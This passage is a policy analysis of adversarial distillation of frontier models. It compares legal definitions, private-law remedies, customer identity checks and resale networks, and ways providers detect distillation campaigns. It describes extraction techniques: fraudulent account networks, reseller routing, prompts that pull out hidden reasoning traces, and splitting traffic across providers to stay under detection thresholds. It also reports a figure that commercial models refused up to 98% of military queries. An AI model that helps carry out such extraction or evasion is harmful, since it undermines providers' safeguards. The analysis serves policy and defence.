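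Read literally, these clauses cover much more than distillation. An engineer at a rival laboratory who asks ChatGPT to fix a bug in training code is using its output to develop a competing model, even if none of that output enters the training data.

The clauses forbid customers from using outputs to build a model that competes with the provider, regardless of whether the customer deceived the provider, how many outputs it used, what country it is from or how dangerous its model is. It is hard to decide what counts as competing when the provider sells a general-purpose model. A hospital's small model for sorting appointment requests probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a start-up's coding assistant does.

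### How the policy definitions differ

Representative Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283 (the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*), targets what it terms a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
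- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to train or improve another model

Since any one of these is enough, the definition covers a customer who gives a real name, pays the full price and breaks only the provider's terms. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects to this part. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and frequently prohibit conduct that poses little security risk. Under the bill's wording, a company could widen a federal prohibition by changing its terms. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

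The bill's measures apply to any "entity of concern", which includes any foreign person or organisation based in or controlled from China, Russia or another designated country. The term also includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever that person is, although CNAS describes it as limited to actors linked to designated countries. A French start-up or a Canadian university that broke OpenAI's terms could therefore qualify, but an American company that did the same could not. Huizenga's June *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* repeats both definitions.

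CNAS limits its definition to work for foreign adversaries and entities under them. It also requires extraction "at scale", to exclude minor violations, but gives no figure. CNAS leaves its list of access violations open-ended so that the definition still works when methods change. By CNAS's account, the House Select Committee on China proposed a narrower definition tied to a fixed list of access violations. The committee's summary of *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) calls the conduct "industrial-scale fraud", which emphasizes deception.

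The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is more concerned with safety. Its 2026 issue brief, also titled *Adversarial Distillation*, describes "malicious actors" who copy a model's capabilities, often in breach of its terms, without copying its safeguards. The brief acknowledges that every extraction method it lists also has benign uses, but it distinguishes them only by the word "malicious", which it doesn't define. An undefined term is adequate for a warning to the industry but not for a legal prohibition.

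| Wording | Conduct | Who is covered | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms | Using output to develop a competing model | Any customer | Any |
| Anthropic's terms | Using the service to build a competing product or model | Any customer | Any |
| H.R. 8283 | Extracting capabilities by evading controls, using false credentials or breaking terms | Penalties apply to foreign persons | Any |
| CNAS | Extracting capabilities through unauthorised access | Anyone developing models for a foreign adversary or entities under it | "At scale" |
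| Frontier Model Forum | Copying capabilities, often covertly or against terms | "Malicious actors" | Unspecified |

A fixed threshold would be a poor way to define scale, because the s1 experiment produced large gains from 1,000 chosen examples, while an ordinary software company may send millions of requests. H.R. 8283 treats volume only as evidence of purpose. An investigator may also consider whether the queries concentrate on particular capabilities, whether several accounts act together, and whether the activity matches another model's development timeline. This approach is more sensible, but an honest company building a coding product on Claude could show several of these signs. The signs are stronger evidence when combined with a false identity.

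### Five hard cases

The table shows how these wordings apply to five cases. In each case, any developer who uses the teacher model does so under its own name and from a permitted country. The last column shows the results under a narrower rule that forbids only using deception to get access for training another model.

| Case | OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms | H.R. 8283 | CNAS | Deceptive-access rule |
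|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university trains a small open model | Forbidden if the model competes | Covered if it breaks the terms, but penalties apply only to a foreign university | Only if it serves a foreign adversary, at scale | Allowed |
| A customer distils for a narrow task | Allowed unless the product competes | Allowed if the terms allow it | Same as above | Allowed |
| A laboratory scrapes published chat transcripts | Bind the laboratory only if it is a customer | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Allowed |
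| A web crawl contains unlabelled model text | Same as above | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Allowed |
| A rival uses the model only as a grader | Forbidden | Covered if it breaks the terms, but penalties apply only to a foreign rival | Only if it serves a foreign adversary, at scale | Allowed |

The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* names Stanford University's Alpaca as one of the first models to show that developers could cheaply imitate another model by training on its outputs. H.R. 8283 has no research exemption. It excludes only training that complies with the provider's terms or has the provider's permission, so a foreign university's legal position would depend on a company that may see the university's model as competition.

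Distilling a model for a narrow task is usually safer for the customer, but the test is still whether the customer competes with the developer. A law firm that distils Claude into a small model for sorting its own documents is unlikely to compete with Anthropic. If the firm sells that model to other firms, Anthropic might reasonably consider it a competitor.

People who publish their chats with a model have agreed to the provider's terms, but a laboratory that collects those transcripts may not have. H.R. 8283 also appears not to apply, because its conditions describe how the attacker queries the model, and a laboratory that only collects transcripts sends no queries. A laboratory could exploit this gap by paying people to question a model and publish the answers. A drafter can close it by treating queries sent on a laboratory's behalf as the laboratory's own.

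A rule shouldn't forbid all training on model outputs, because any developer that crawls the web is likely to collect some AI-generated text, as DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged. A ban that applied however the developer obtained it would require every such developer to find and remove material that is often unlabeled.

Grading is difficult for the opposite reason, because a narrow ban could miss it. A rival may want only a score from the model, and a rule against copying the model's text into training data wouldn't clearly cover that. The bill's words "improve" and "interactions" do cover grading, as does Anthropic's ban on using the service to build a competing product. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models as a routine part of evaluation. A rule that covers every use of a grader to improve a model would restrict that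 work too.

### What private law already covers

A provider's most direct claim is breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the provider must first identify any customer who used a false name or bought through a reseller. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues that the accused laboratories presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what they obtained.

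The terms may be hard to enforce even against a customer the provider can identify. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so a provider may have little to license. They add that federal copyright law may override contract claims meant to fill this gap, and that terms against competition are probably weaker than terms against harmful use.

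Sokhansanj also rules out a direct copyright claim. Distillation doesn't copy a model's software, an AI system cannot be an author, and copyright protects AI-generated text only if a human contributed enough to it. If Congress created a new right in outputs, AI companies could control later uses of text they had not written.

Trade secret law requires a company to make reasonable efforts to keep its information secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the most helpful precedent for AI companies, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could request a quote, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten Compulife's business. An AI company could similarly argue that millions of answers together disclose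 a secret even though no single answer does.

Sokhansanj doubts that this would succeed, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. The quotes in that case came from stored records that a competitor could gradually reassemble, whereas a language model generates its answers. A student model trained on those answers imitates the teacher's behaviour without recovering the teacher's weights.

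The trade secret argument is stronger for hidden reasoning traces, since providers take steps to conceal them. Sokhansanj accepts that obtaining full hidden reasoning would change the analysis, but says there is no evidence that distillers have done so. Google and Anthropic have reported attempts, and CNAS says that carefully written prompts can still get American models to reveal their reasoning. A company that could prove a successful extraction would have a much better trade secret case than one that could only show how many ordinary answers a distiller had collected.

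IAPS wants Congress to settle the question by statute. Its proposed amendment would deem any entity of concern that the government identifies under H.R. 8283 to have taken part in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. This would allow further sanctions without proof that a model's ordinary answers were secret. The argument for the amendment is that detecting a campaign and closing its accounts does little to hinder a foreign laboratory that can open new ones.

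Sokhansanj worries that such a definition would spread to private lawsuits and broader legislation, and eventually give companies property rights in model behaviour. IAPS's wording reduces this risk because it applies only to entities that the government has identified. But this limit is weaker than it looks, because the bill lets the government identify any foreign person who trains a model in breach of a provider's terms.

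The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, fits deceptive access better than forbidden uses of outputs. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the law concerns which parts of a computer system someone may enter. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a forbidden model on the answers probably breaks only a contract.

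Existing law offers much more protection against false credentials and evaded account closures than against training on the answers. Sokhansanj compares a customer who returns under a false name after the provider closes the account with the defendants in *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud, and that selling them may be a crime in many countries.

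### Competition, research and exemptions

Elon Musk testified that AI companies generally distil one another's models, which makes it hard to defend a broad ban as protection against an unusual abuse. If nearly every developer breaks the ban, the provider can choose which competitors to pursue. Large companies could keep distilling their own frontier models into cheaper ones while preventing smaller developers from learning from them.

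Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation helps developers who lack the largest companies' computing power and user data. If the leading laboratories could learn from everyone else's work while legally preventing others from learning from their models, control of AI would become more concentrated. The White House has accepted part of this argument. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

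H.R. 8283 applies only to distillation from closed-source models, so training on an open-weight model falls outside its definition. Maldonado thinks this is the right target but worries that political pressure could extend the law later. She would therefore add explicit exemptions for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. The bill already has one narrow exemption, under which a service does not count as a provider of fraudulent accounts merely because it helps people in a country of concern reach the internet for free expression.

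The government may also need to explain its own position on distillation. According to Maldonado, the Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy directs it to buy models free of usage policies that limit lawful military use, and one study found that commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. This creates pressure to train models that don't refuse such queries. Maldonado considers distillation from a lawfully obtained model entirely different from fraudulent extraction, and wants Congress to make the distinction explicit. That distinction would be easier to maintain if the offence were fraud rather than breach of a company's terms.

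The breadth of the definition also affects companies that don't distil. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports strong action, acknowledges that trade restrictions on the accused laboratories would require American cloud providers to screen customers. Full sanctions could raise difficult questions for American companies whose products are built on Chinese open-weight models. A definition that included every foreign developer that breaches a company's terms would add to these burdens.

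A rule against deceptive access avoids most of the competition problem. The university and the narrow-task customer could keep working under their own names, and disputes between American companies would remain ordinary contract disputes. The rule would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes, because American providers block access from China, so a laboratory there generally has to hide its location or use an intermediary that hides it. Sokhansanj opposes treating distillation as theft and Maldonado wants Congress to pass an amended bill, but both accept false accounts and evasion of access controls as the proper target.

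The wording still needs care, because a provider could bring back its broad contractual ban on competitors through the sign-up form. If the provider asked customers whether they planned to train a competing model, a false answer would be deception. A drafter can avoid this by listing the false statements that count as deception, such as those about identity, ownership or location, and leaving out statements about purpose. Returning after the provider has closed an account should also count. Security researchers who test a provider's defences under assumed names would need an exemption, perhaps on condition that they don't use the outputs to train a general-purpose model.

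Under this narrower rule, an American company could openly buy access to a model, distil a dangerous cyber skill from it and publish the resulting weights, and the provider would have only a contract claim. CNAS's definition wouldn't cover this case either. To keep dangerous skills from spreading, a drafter could add a separate ban on distilling them that applies to everyone, including those who obtained access honestly. That ban would need a published list of the skills and evidence that distillation transfers them, but it wouldn't need to restrict training on translations, summaries or ordinary code.

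## Checking who is buying access

A rule against deceptive access only works if providers ask customers who they are, because a laboratory that never had to state its name, owners or location hasn't lied about them. Providers have added these questions since 2025, borrowing many of them from banks.

### What banks have to know

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns or controls it, before giving access. A US bank must verify the name, address, date of birth and identification number of anyone opening a personal account. For a company, rules in force since 2018 generally require the bank to identify each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. The bank must also understand what the account is for, watch for activity that doesn't fit, and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

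An AI provider can copy most of these steps but would achieve less with them. A bank can freeze a suspect's money, but a provider can't recall an answer it has already sent. Banks also share the same legal duties, so a customer refused by one faces similar questions at the next, while American AI providers mostly write their own rules.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that was closer to the banking model. It would have required companies that rent out cloud computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and those customers' owners, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The other, which Trump had signed in 2021,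 contained the basic instruction to identify customers.

Even if finalised, the rule would probably have missed most distillation, because it covered services that let customers run software they choose. A customer who sends questions to a finished model through an API doesn't do that. A new version would have to explicitly cover model access.

### Location, ownership and payment

The simplest check is a region block, which refuses customers who appear to be in a country where the provider doesn't sell. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their products out of China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A block stops people who connect directly and use their real billing details, but it does little against a laboratory that buys through an intermediary in a permitted country.

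Chinese companies could also buy access openly through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations that are controlled, through their ownership, from places where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic's reasons included distillation and Chinese laws that can compel companies to share data with intelligence services.

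The exact threshold matters for joint ventures. A business owned half by a Chinese company and half by a German one falls just outside Anthropic's numerical test, although the broader wording about control might still cover it. The US Affiliates Rule, which extends trade restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, starts at 50% ownership, but the government has suspended it until November 2026, according to IAPS. The 25% threshold used by banks would also reveal smaller stakes, but banks only have to identify those owners, not refuse the customer.

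TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the policy could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Much of that presumably came from subsidiaries that had not hidden their owners. The rule was less useful against buyers that hid their ownership, and the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began more than seven months later.

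Payment details can reveal some of what buyers conceal. A card or bank transfer can usually be traced to an institution that has identified its customer, and the use of one card on several accounts suggests that the accounts are connected. Shared payment methods were among the signs that led Anthropic to connect the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek. But when a laboratory pays a reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's payment. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency is helping this market, which makes the laboratory's payment even harder for a provider to see. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, so it has an interest in the finding.

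### Identity checks before and after suspicion

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. Customers had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country to use the most advanced models on the company's API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a process that, by October 2026, had two parts. To verify a business, OpenAI may ask for its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents and an account of what it does, and may check these against public records. To verify their identity, a person shows an original ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Some products require only one of these checks, and some models need separate approval afterwards. The published requirements don't mention who owns the customer, which a bank would have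 to establish.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation. If every account required verification, a network of 20,000 would need documents from 20,000 people. But customers who fail verification keep their existing access, so the check protects only the models and features that require it.

Anthropic more often asks for identification after users already have access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes ID and selfie checks for certain capabilities and during routine integrity checks. A privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 covers people whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. A spokesperson said the policy would affect only a small subset of users, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

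Checking every customer before granting access is more intrusive than checking only those who look suspicious, but it can stop a distiller before it receives any answers. If a provider waits for suspicion, most customers are never checked, but a distiller can collect answers until something looks wrong, and one that runs a network of accounts can treat each account as disposable.

### Stronger models and newer accounts

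A provider can reserve its strictest checks for its most capable models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to businesses in Daybreak, a programme for approved testers. It planned a version with more cybersecurity safeguards for paying ChatGPT users. Both versions block the model's most advanced cyber skills, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. People on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan get no access, The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported.

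OpenAI designed these tiers mainly to prevent cyber misuse. They should also make dangerous cyber skills harder to distil, since fewer customers can access those skills and OpenAI can examine each customer more closely. The tiers protect general coding ability much less, because anyone on an expensive enough plan can use it.

Verifying a customer identifies the account holder but not the other people who use the account. This limit became apparent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of sorting customers by nationality, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Sorting them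 would have been hard because a business customer may have built a model into its internal tools, where employees of many nationalities use it and automated agents send requests on their behalf.

Providers can also limit how much a new account may use. OpenAI has long raised API customers' limits as they spend more and their accounts get older. The campaigns companies have disclosed suggest that such limits would have to be extremely low to work alone. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, which a programmer with a coding agent can easily exceed.

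Usage limits work better when each account is expensive to create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an identity check adds $100 to the cost of a false account. A campaign with 25,000 accounts would cost $2.5 million more. If new accounts could make only ten exchanges a day, the same campaign would need 64,000 accounts, and the extra cost would be $6.4 million. That would be a significant addition to the $9 million to $24 million that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns would have cost at o1's list price, based on Lambert's token estimate. But that limit would also make the product nearly useless to an honest new programmer, so a provider would need to lift it quickly for customers who verify their identity.

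### Following a request through the supply chain

A request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. CNAS divides what these companies can observe into the customer's identity, the network location a request comes from, behaviour over time, and the content of prompts. The table applies these categories to the main links in this chain.

| Link | Identity | Network origin | Behaviour | Prompts | Incentive to stop distillation |
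|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Account holder | Last sender | All use of that API | Yes | Strong |
| Cloud platform | Account holder | Last sender | All use of that platform | Yes, but promises limit their use | Mixed |
| Routing service | Its own customer | Its customer's connection | Requests it forwards | Yes, in principle | Weak |
| Access reseller | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes, if it forwards them | Opposed |
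| End user | Knows its own | Knows its own | Knows its own | Writes them | None, if it is distilling |

A developer such as Anthropic has the best view and the most reason to act, because helping a competitor would cost it more than it earns from the distiller's requests. But it sees only its own API. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. If a distiller spreads its requests over a developer's API and two cloud platforms, each company sees only part of the campaign.

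Cloud companies have weaker reasons than model developers to check who is buying access. They earn money from whichever models their customers want, and they offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Their contracts with developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for preventing distillation.

Cloud platforms have also promised customers confidentiality. Amazon guarantees that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". A hospital or bank may need that promise before it can use the service. Amazon can still verify its own customers, so a developer could make equivalent identity and ownership checks a condition of offering its model on a cloud platform, without needing to see anyone's prompts.

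Routing services let a customer reach many companies' models through a single connection. Software companies use them to find the cheapest suitable model or to switch when one provider has an outage. A routing service can present its own credentials and network location to the provider, so a request from a Chinese laboratory looks like any other request from that service. The service may hold records that identify the laboratory, but it has no obligation to share them. One service lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers allow distillation, but this only helps customers who want to comply.

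CNAS thinks routing services could become useful allies because they depend on continued access to American models. This gives developers leverage to require the services to check their customers, as the 2024 proposal would have required of cloud companies' foreign resellers. But customers can also run routing software themselves, in which case no outside company holds any records.

Access resellers, which CNAS calls "transfer stations", sell access to models without the provider's permission. Some forward every request and could read them all, while others only sell credentials and see little of the traffic. Their business depends on concealing their customers. When a request comes through a reseller, the provider may see a false name, a permitted location, and ordinary use mixed in with the distillation. Because prompts must still reach the model in readable form, providers also examine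 traffic for signs of distillation.

### What is known about the resale market

In the largest case that Anthropic has described, one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. IAPS treats these as 20,000 of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't say so. If IAPS is right, closing this network would have removed most of the accounts across the three campaigns in that disclosure.

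Other evidence suggests an established trade with many sellers. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Its internet scans suggest that much of the supporting infrastructure is in Hong Kong and Singapore. One operator lists the cost of banned accounts alongside its ordinary business expenses.

According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. A provider that checks only its API customers therefore leaves subscriptions open as another route.

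*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial APIs, attributes the ordinary demand for resellers partly to researchers in blocked regions, who submit many papers to the main AI conferences and need frontier models for their work. Official prices, which providers set with businesses in mind, can also be too high for students. These customers keep the resellers in business, and distillers can hide among them. A provider could draw some of these customers away from resellers by selling limited access to verified researchers, but this would conflict with a complete regional ban.

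The study mainly concerns resellers' deceptive claims about which model they supply. A laboratory that pays for a frontier model may receive answers from a cheaper one, which would damage its training data. The agencies say that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks on the data they collect, and these checks may catch some of the substitutions.

Shutting down resellers is slow because their operators can be in several countries. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that had resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The case didn't concern distillation, as the service's customers were making intimate deepfake images. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that Washington already has the tools to act against resellers.

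### Who bears the cost

Identity checks involve collecting sensitive images of passports and faces. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which holds the images under Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. This limits who holds the data, but customers still have to trust a company they didn't choose. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention and its connection to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies.

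The checks also exclude people who appear to be legitimate customers. In October 2026 a Russian citizen said that Anthropic had suspended his account immediately after he verified it with his passport, although he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and Claude is available there. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reported his account and similar complaints from Russians in Armenia and elsewhere. The Insider could not establish why Anthropic had suspended them.

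*Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a solo developer who submitted a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese. The name didn't match his English-language account, and the system would not let him try again with his passport. OpenAI says that staff can't manually override verification results. These complaints are individual and unconfirmed, and neither company has published how often it rejects legitimate customers. A resale network can cope with a rejected account far more easily than a single developer can.

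People whom providers exclude may buy access through resellers instead, and may lose privacy by doing so. According to CNAS, the House Select Committee on China found that some major resellers send traffic over networks run by Chinese state-linked telecom companies. Chinese law requires those companies to cooperate with the security services.

Others will switch to a different model. The absence of OpenAI's products has helped Chinese models grow at home, according to Dawn. This is a drawback for a policy meant to preserve a national lead, since every subsidiary that Anthropic turns away is a potential paying customer for Alibaba or DeepSeek. A distiller can also move to an American provider with weaker checks. IAPS therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop minimum standards that include access controls, mainly for the smaller model providers, cloud platforms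 and routing services that lack the leading laboratories' expertise.

### Signs that the checks are failing

The number of accounts a provider has banned is a poor measure of success, because it rises both when checks improve and when resellers open more accounts. Recording how each fraudulent account got in is more informative, because the provider can then strengthen the weakest route without re-checking every customer. After the February campaigns, Anthropic found that people most often created fraudulent accounts through the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three.

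Resale prices can also indicate whether checks are making accounts scarce, since scarcity should raise prices. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that developers in China could buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. This suggests that access is easy to get, although the price may also be low because some sellers substitute a cheaper model. A provider would need to confirm that the seller is supplying the real model before treating a low price as evidence that its checks are failing.

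The Straits Times reported that Chinese organisations also document their use of American models, but older documents may describe access from before the current checks. A paper that reports collecting outputs from a model released after its provider tightened the rules would be much stronger evidence that the checks are failing than one that used GPT-4o in 2024.

Providers could test their checks by buying access from resellers and tracing which customer accounts the requests pass through. If those accounts were never verified, providers should verify more customers. If the accounts passed verification, they were probably opened with false documents or by people standing in for the real buyer, and asking more customers for the same documents would mostly burden honest ones.

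## Spotting distillation in API traffic and sharing the evidence

Some distillers will pass any identity check, so a provider also has to judge accounts by what they do. This is hard because most of a distiller's requests look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that any consultancy might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with transparent reasoning. The pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

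### Telling a distiller from a heavy user

High volume alone is weak evidence of distillation. An insurer that uses Claude to sort claims may send the same instructions a million times a month, each time with a different claim attached. A distiller uses each answer as a training example, so its requests are more likely to be varied problems that all practise one skill. Anthropic therefore looks for high volume in a few areas, repetitive prompt structures, and content that a developer would want for training.

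Each sign also has innocent explanations, as the table shows.

| Sign | What suggests distillation | Honest use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure | Many accounts send variations of one template | An app sends one template for all its users |
| Narrow coverage | Requests concentrate on a skill worth training, such as agentic coding | A software company uses the model only for code |
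| Coordinated timing | Separate accounts start and stop together | Several businesses run scheduled jobs at midnight |
| Shared payments | Accounts in different names use one card | An agency pays for its clients' accounts |
| Rapid switching | Apparently unrelated accounts move to a new model together | Developers try a new model on release day |

Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek. It concluded that the operators were spreading requests over many accounts to collect answers faster and avoid detection.

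A single request can be suspicious if it asks for something that ordinary customers don't need. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. That is fewer than four requests per user on average, so a limit on volume would have caught few of them. A detector that examines individual prompts can work against such attempts. It is much less useful when a distiller wants coding skills, as MiniMax did, and asks for ordinary coding help.

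### Why false alarms matter so much

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It therefore flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest accounts, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers.

In general, if $b$ is the share of accounts that distil, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged accounts that are distilling is

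$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% reduces the number of innocent accounts flagged to about 100 and raises $P$ to about 90%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would catch 50 more distillers but still flag all 9,990 innocent accounts. A provider that plans to close accounts automatically should therefore reduce false alarms first.

A provider would also struggle to prove that its detector had a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. To be 95% confident, it would need to test the detector on about 30,000 accounts known to be honest and get no false alarms. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because a provider knows only about the distillers it has found. Anthropic's announcement gives neither figure for its detectors.

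Looking for coordination between accounts can reduce false alarms without a better prompt detector. Suppose the same provider sorts its accounts into 50,000 groups of 20, using signs of common control such as payment details, and investigates a group only when the original detector flags at least five of its members. If false alarms on honest accounts are independent, a group of 20 honest accounts has about a 1.4 in a million chance of reaching five flags, so the provider would expect 0.07 false investigations across all 50,000 groups. A group of 20 distillers would reach five flags 99.4% of the time, even if the detector had only a 50% chance of flagging each account.

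In practice, false alarms are correlated. Twenty employees who use the same internal tool and company card may all trigger the detector together. The provider therefore has to check the links it finds against what customers have told it. Twenty accounts that share a card and prompt template are unremarkable if one company openly registered them, but suspicious if their owners claim to be unrelated and live in different countries. That contradiction is also evidence of deceptive access, whatever the customers did with the answers.

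Access resellers make this comparison less useful, because their ordinary customers may appear under the same payment details and network connections as distillers. By linking the accounts, a provider can identify the reseller but not which of its customers is distilling. CNAS believes providers cannot reliably distinguish this mixed traffic from normal use by its behaviour.

### From suspicious accounts to a named laboratory

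A company that has shown accounts are distilling still needs evidence of who controls them. For its February accusations, Anthropic says it compared the accounts' IP addresses (which identify internet connections), technical infrastructure, and request metadata (the information that accompanies a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic's evidence differed between the three laboratories. It says it used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The Moonshot campaign was harder to recognise because its operators used hundreds of accounts of several types, but metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product roadmap.

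MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release is weak evidence of who ran the campaign, since many customers try new models immediately. It is better evidence that the operators were following Anthropic's releases closely. Anthropic also detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could compare the traffic with the later product. This timing makes it more likely that Claude's answers were used in training, though only evidence from the finished model could test that directly.

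Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic published its conclusions and an approximation of one prompt, but no logs, account records or IP addresses. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold them, since publishing them could expose innocent customers and show distillers which traces to remove. But without them, a reader can't rule out that someone else copied the staff details or that a reseller's other customers sent some of the traffic.

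OpenAI's account in September has the same limitation. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that it offered no hard evidence. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users it linked to Moonshot or how often the extraction succeeded, and wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor.

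Anthropic accused Moonshot again in September, saying that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Accusations from two competitors are stronger evidence than an accusation from one if each reached its conclusion independently. But when the companies exchange indicators, one may be repeating the other's suspicion.

Maldonado wants stronger standards of evidence and federal standards for detecting extraction and attributing it to an actor. A company could meet such a standard without publishing customer records by letting an independent examiner inspect them in confidence. The examiner could report how many accounts the evidence covers, how strongly it links them to the accused laboratory, and which innocent explanations remain. Such a review matters most when the government relies on a company's accusation to impose a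 penalty.

### Campaigns split across companies

A distiller can avoid attention by splitting its traffic among several companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four companies each investigate when they find 300 accounts using the same unusual template. A campaign with 800 accounts, split equally, would put 200 on each company's service and trigger no investigation. Each company could lower its threshold, but would then investigate more innocent customers. If the companies shared their findings, they could see the whole campaign without lowering their thresholds.

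The main place for such comparisons is the Frontier Model Forum, which also includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In April 2026 The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation. OpenAI later shared its findings about the July campaign with the Forum and government information-sharing channels. Anthropic says it also sends technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities.

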